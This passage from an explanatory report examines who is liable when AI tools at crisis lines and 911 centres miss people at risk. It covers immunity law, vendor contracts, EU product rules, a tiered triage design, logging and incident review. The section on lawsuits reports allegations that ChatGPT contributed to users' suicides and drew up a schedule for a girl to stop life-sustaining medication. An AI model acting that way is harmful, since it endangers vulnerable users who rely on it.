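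The log of one call doesn't show the false alarms on other calls. Copenhagen's dispatchers were usually correct when they disagreed with an alert, so blaming one for overriding a correct alert would be hindsight. Reviewers could still fairly check whether she at least asked again if the patient was conscious and breathing.

If a better tool's alerts were right in nine out of ten disagreements with staff, ignoring one without asking anything more would be hard to excuse. Investigators therefore need to know how often the alert was right when staff disagreed with it, which a general accuracy figure does not measure.

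Managers also need to be careful about which mistakes they punish. If a dispatcher gets into trouble for ignoring a correct alert but never for following a wrong one, she will learn to follow every alert, and the software will in effect make the decisions.

### Who can a family sue in the United States?

Suing a 911 centre is difficult. State laws differ, but they commonly protect emergency lines and their staff from claims of ordinary negligence, though not from claims of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Courts in many states also hold that a service's duty to protect the public is not a duty to any particular caller, unless the service has created a special relationship with that caller.

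*DeLong v. County of Erie*, which New York's highest court decided in 1983, shows how such a relationship can arise. A woman rang 911 about a burglar. The call taker assured her that help was coming, but wrote down the wrong house number, and the intruder killed her. The court upheld an award of $800,000, partly because she had relied on the assurance and stayed in the house. A caller might rely in the same way on a voice agent that said help was coming but failed to pass on the call. No court seems to have decided such a case.

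The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers at non-profit and government organisations, including crisis counsellors, from liability for ordinary negligence in their duties. It does not cover gross negligence or recklessness, and it does not protect paid staff or the organisation. A family might therefore be able to sue a crisis charity but not the volunteer who sent the AI's draft. The volunteer could still face public blame and feel guilty. Some states go further. A 2023 law in Washington State, for instance, protects 988 staff from liability for dispatching decisions they make in good faith under approved procedures.

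Legislators wrote these protections with human mistakes in mind, and it is unclear how they apply when software makes the mistake. A centre could also lose its protection if its own tests showed that a voice agent missed a third of callers with chest pain and it kept using the agent, because a court might well call that gross negligence. This risk gives cautious managers a reason not to run such tests.

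### Contracts and the EU's new product rules

A helpline that has to pay damages may be unable to recover them from its software vendor. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes a customer, often at a year's fees, and make the customer responsible for checking the output. If a helpline pays $60,000 a year and a court orders it to pay a family $3 million, it could recover at most 2 percent under such a cap. The family never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't bind them and they can still sue the vendor directly. But some contracts also require the customer to reimburse the vendor for such claims.

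Helplines can negotiate for a higher liability limit in cases of death or injury, access to the software's logs, and prompt notice of faults that other customers discover. A small charity has little power to insist on these terms, so a network such as 988 would do better to negotiate on behalf of all its centres.

The EU is making it easier to sue the manufacturer. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and AI. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, even if it took care. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

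Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is also not reduced because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A vendor therefore could not defeat a family's claim by showing that a counsellor had approved the draft, although it might seek a contribution from the helpline afterwards. A contract also cannot exclude the vendor's liability to the family.

The family must still prove that the software was defective, and one missed message is not enough to do that. Courts have no settled standard for deciding whether a tool such as a risk score that misses one suicidal person in seven is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A helpline that substantially modifies a product it has bought can also become liable as the manufacturer, and retraining a model on the line's own conversations might count as such a modification. Systems already on the market stay under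 the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

### Lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

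At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined this and similar suits into one coordinated proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, some about mental health problems rather than deaths. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and describes them all as wrongful death suits. In August, another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a verdict.

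Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide who was responsible. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits by families, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims now extend beyond suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medication that was keeping her alive.

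These cases could help determine whether a conversation with AI counts as a product, what a developer must do when a user mentions suicide, and how a family can prove that a chatbot contributed to a death. A federal judge in Florida gave a provisional answer to the first question in May 2025, when she allowed claims about the design of the Character.AI app to proceed in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

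The cases against OpenAI will have limited lessons for helplines, because ChatGPT's users had no counsellor or helpline between them and the developer. OpenAI's defence would also be much weaker on a crisis line. The developer of a general chatbot can claim to have done its part if the chatbot sent someone to 988, but a person who texts 988 has already followed that advice.

### Naming who decides

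Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting liability law to solve the whole problem. Compensation comes after the harm, and deciding who pays does not establish who should have prevented the harm or give that person the means to do so. Steigerwald and colleagues propose that organisations specify who has authority over each part of a system and plan how to pass a conversation to a human, with a backup in case the system fails.

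The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Shahin and Masry (2026), in *A conceptual multi-agent architecture for mental health triage*. They designed it for Syria, which has 0.37 psychiatrists per 100,000 people. Software would sort people who seek help into four tiers of severity, and the plan names a decision-maker and a liable party for each:

| Tier | Who decides | Who is liable for the decision |
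|---|---|---|
| Crisis and severe | A licensed clinician, before anyone acts | The clinician |
| Moderate | A community health worker, following a clinician's protocol | The health worker, under the organisation's protocol |
| Mild | Software sends self-help material, and a health worker reviews these cases daily | The organisation |

If the software's recommendation was itself defective, the organisation would be liable, though it might have an agreement to recover money from the company running the system. Shahin and Masry stress that none of this has effect until it is written into a contract. They have not built the system, and they describe their workload estimate of 10 to 15 severe or crisis cases a day for each clinician as an assumption.

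The plan's clarity is an advantage over a general promise of human oversight. A clinician can also safely disagree with the software, since the organisation would log the disagreement but not hold it against her. But the software chooses the tier. It would have put the man with the dog in the mild tier, sent him self-help material and left his case for the next daily review, so the clinician with authority over crises would never have seen him. Naming a decision-maker for each tier assigns responsibility well for the dangerous cases that the software recognises. The organisation would need another way to find the rest, such as having a person read a sample of mild cases within minutes.

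### Logs and incident reports

None of these schemes works without evidence. For the case of the missed message, a line would need a log of:

- the software's version, settings and alert threshold
- every score, including those too low to raise an alert
- what the counsellor or supervisor saw on her screen, and when
- what she did next, and how long she took
- how many contacts she had open, and who was supervising
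- every attempted handover, and how long the person waited

Scores that raised no alert are the easiest to leave out of a log, but they matter most when the system has missed someone at risk. Shahin and Masry propose attaching a cryptographic code to each message between parts of the system, so that an investigator could tell if somebody had altered it later. The investigator still couldn't tell from even a perfect log whether the counsellor was paying attention.

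Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Shahin and Masry would delete conversation data once follow-up ends, after about three months, because the data could endanger people in a country with heavy surveillance. But a family in California generally has two years to sue over a wrongful death. A helpline could delete most records early and keep a sealed copy whenever somebody reports an incident. It would also have to stop managers from using such detailed logs to monitor staff minute by minute, or counsellors will concentrate on how they look in the log.

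An incident report should start a review while people still remember what happened. 988's policy requires a review when emergency services are sent, but not when a line fails to send them, so a line that adds AI would need other triggers. The line could review any contact in which the software gave a low risk score and the person then called 911, contacted the line again within a day or turned out to have attempted suicide. It could also review cases where a counsellor caught the software's error in time, which are likely to be more common and easier to discuss.

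Shahin and Masry would suspend the affected software immediately after any missed crisis, until a clinician, a technical expert and an ethics representative had reviewed it. Taken literally, this rule would keep the software switched off most of the time. They aim for software that detects at least 95 percent of crises. At that detection rate, if it found 10 to 15 genuine cases a day for each clinician, it would miss one every day or two. A workable rule would suspend the software when misses exceeded the rate the helpline had accepted in advance, or when a miss revealed a new kind of fault.

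Staff will report mistakes only if reporting is safe. In American aviation, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to a NASA-run system, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Helplines could gain even more from sharing reports, because one vendor may supply the same model to dozens of them. If the model fails to flag that a man who has given away his dog may be suicidal, it will probably miss a similar message at another helpline, which can prepare for that only if the first helpline is free to share what happened.
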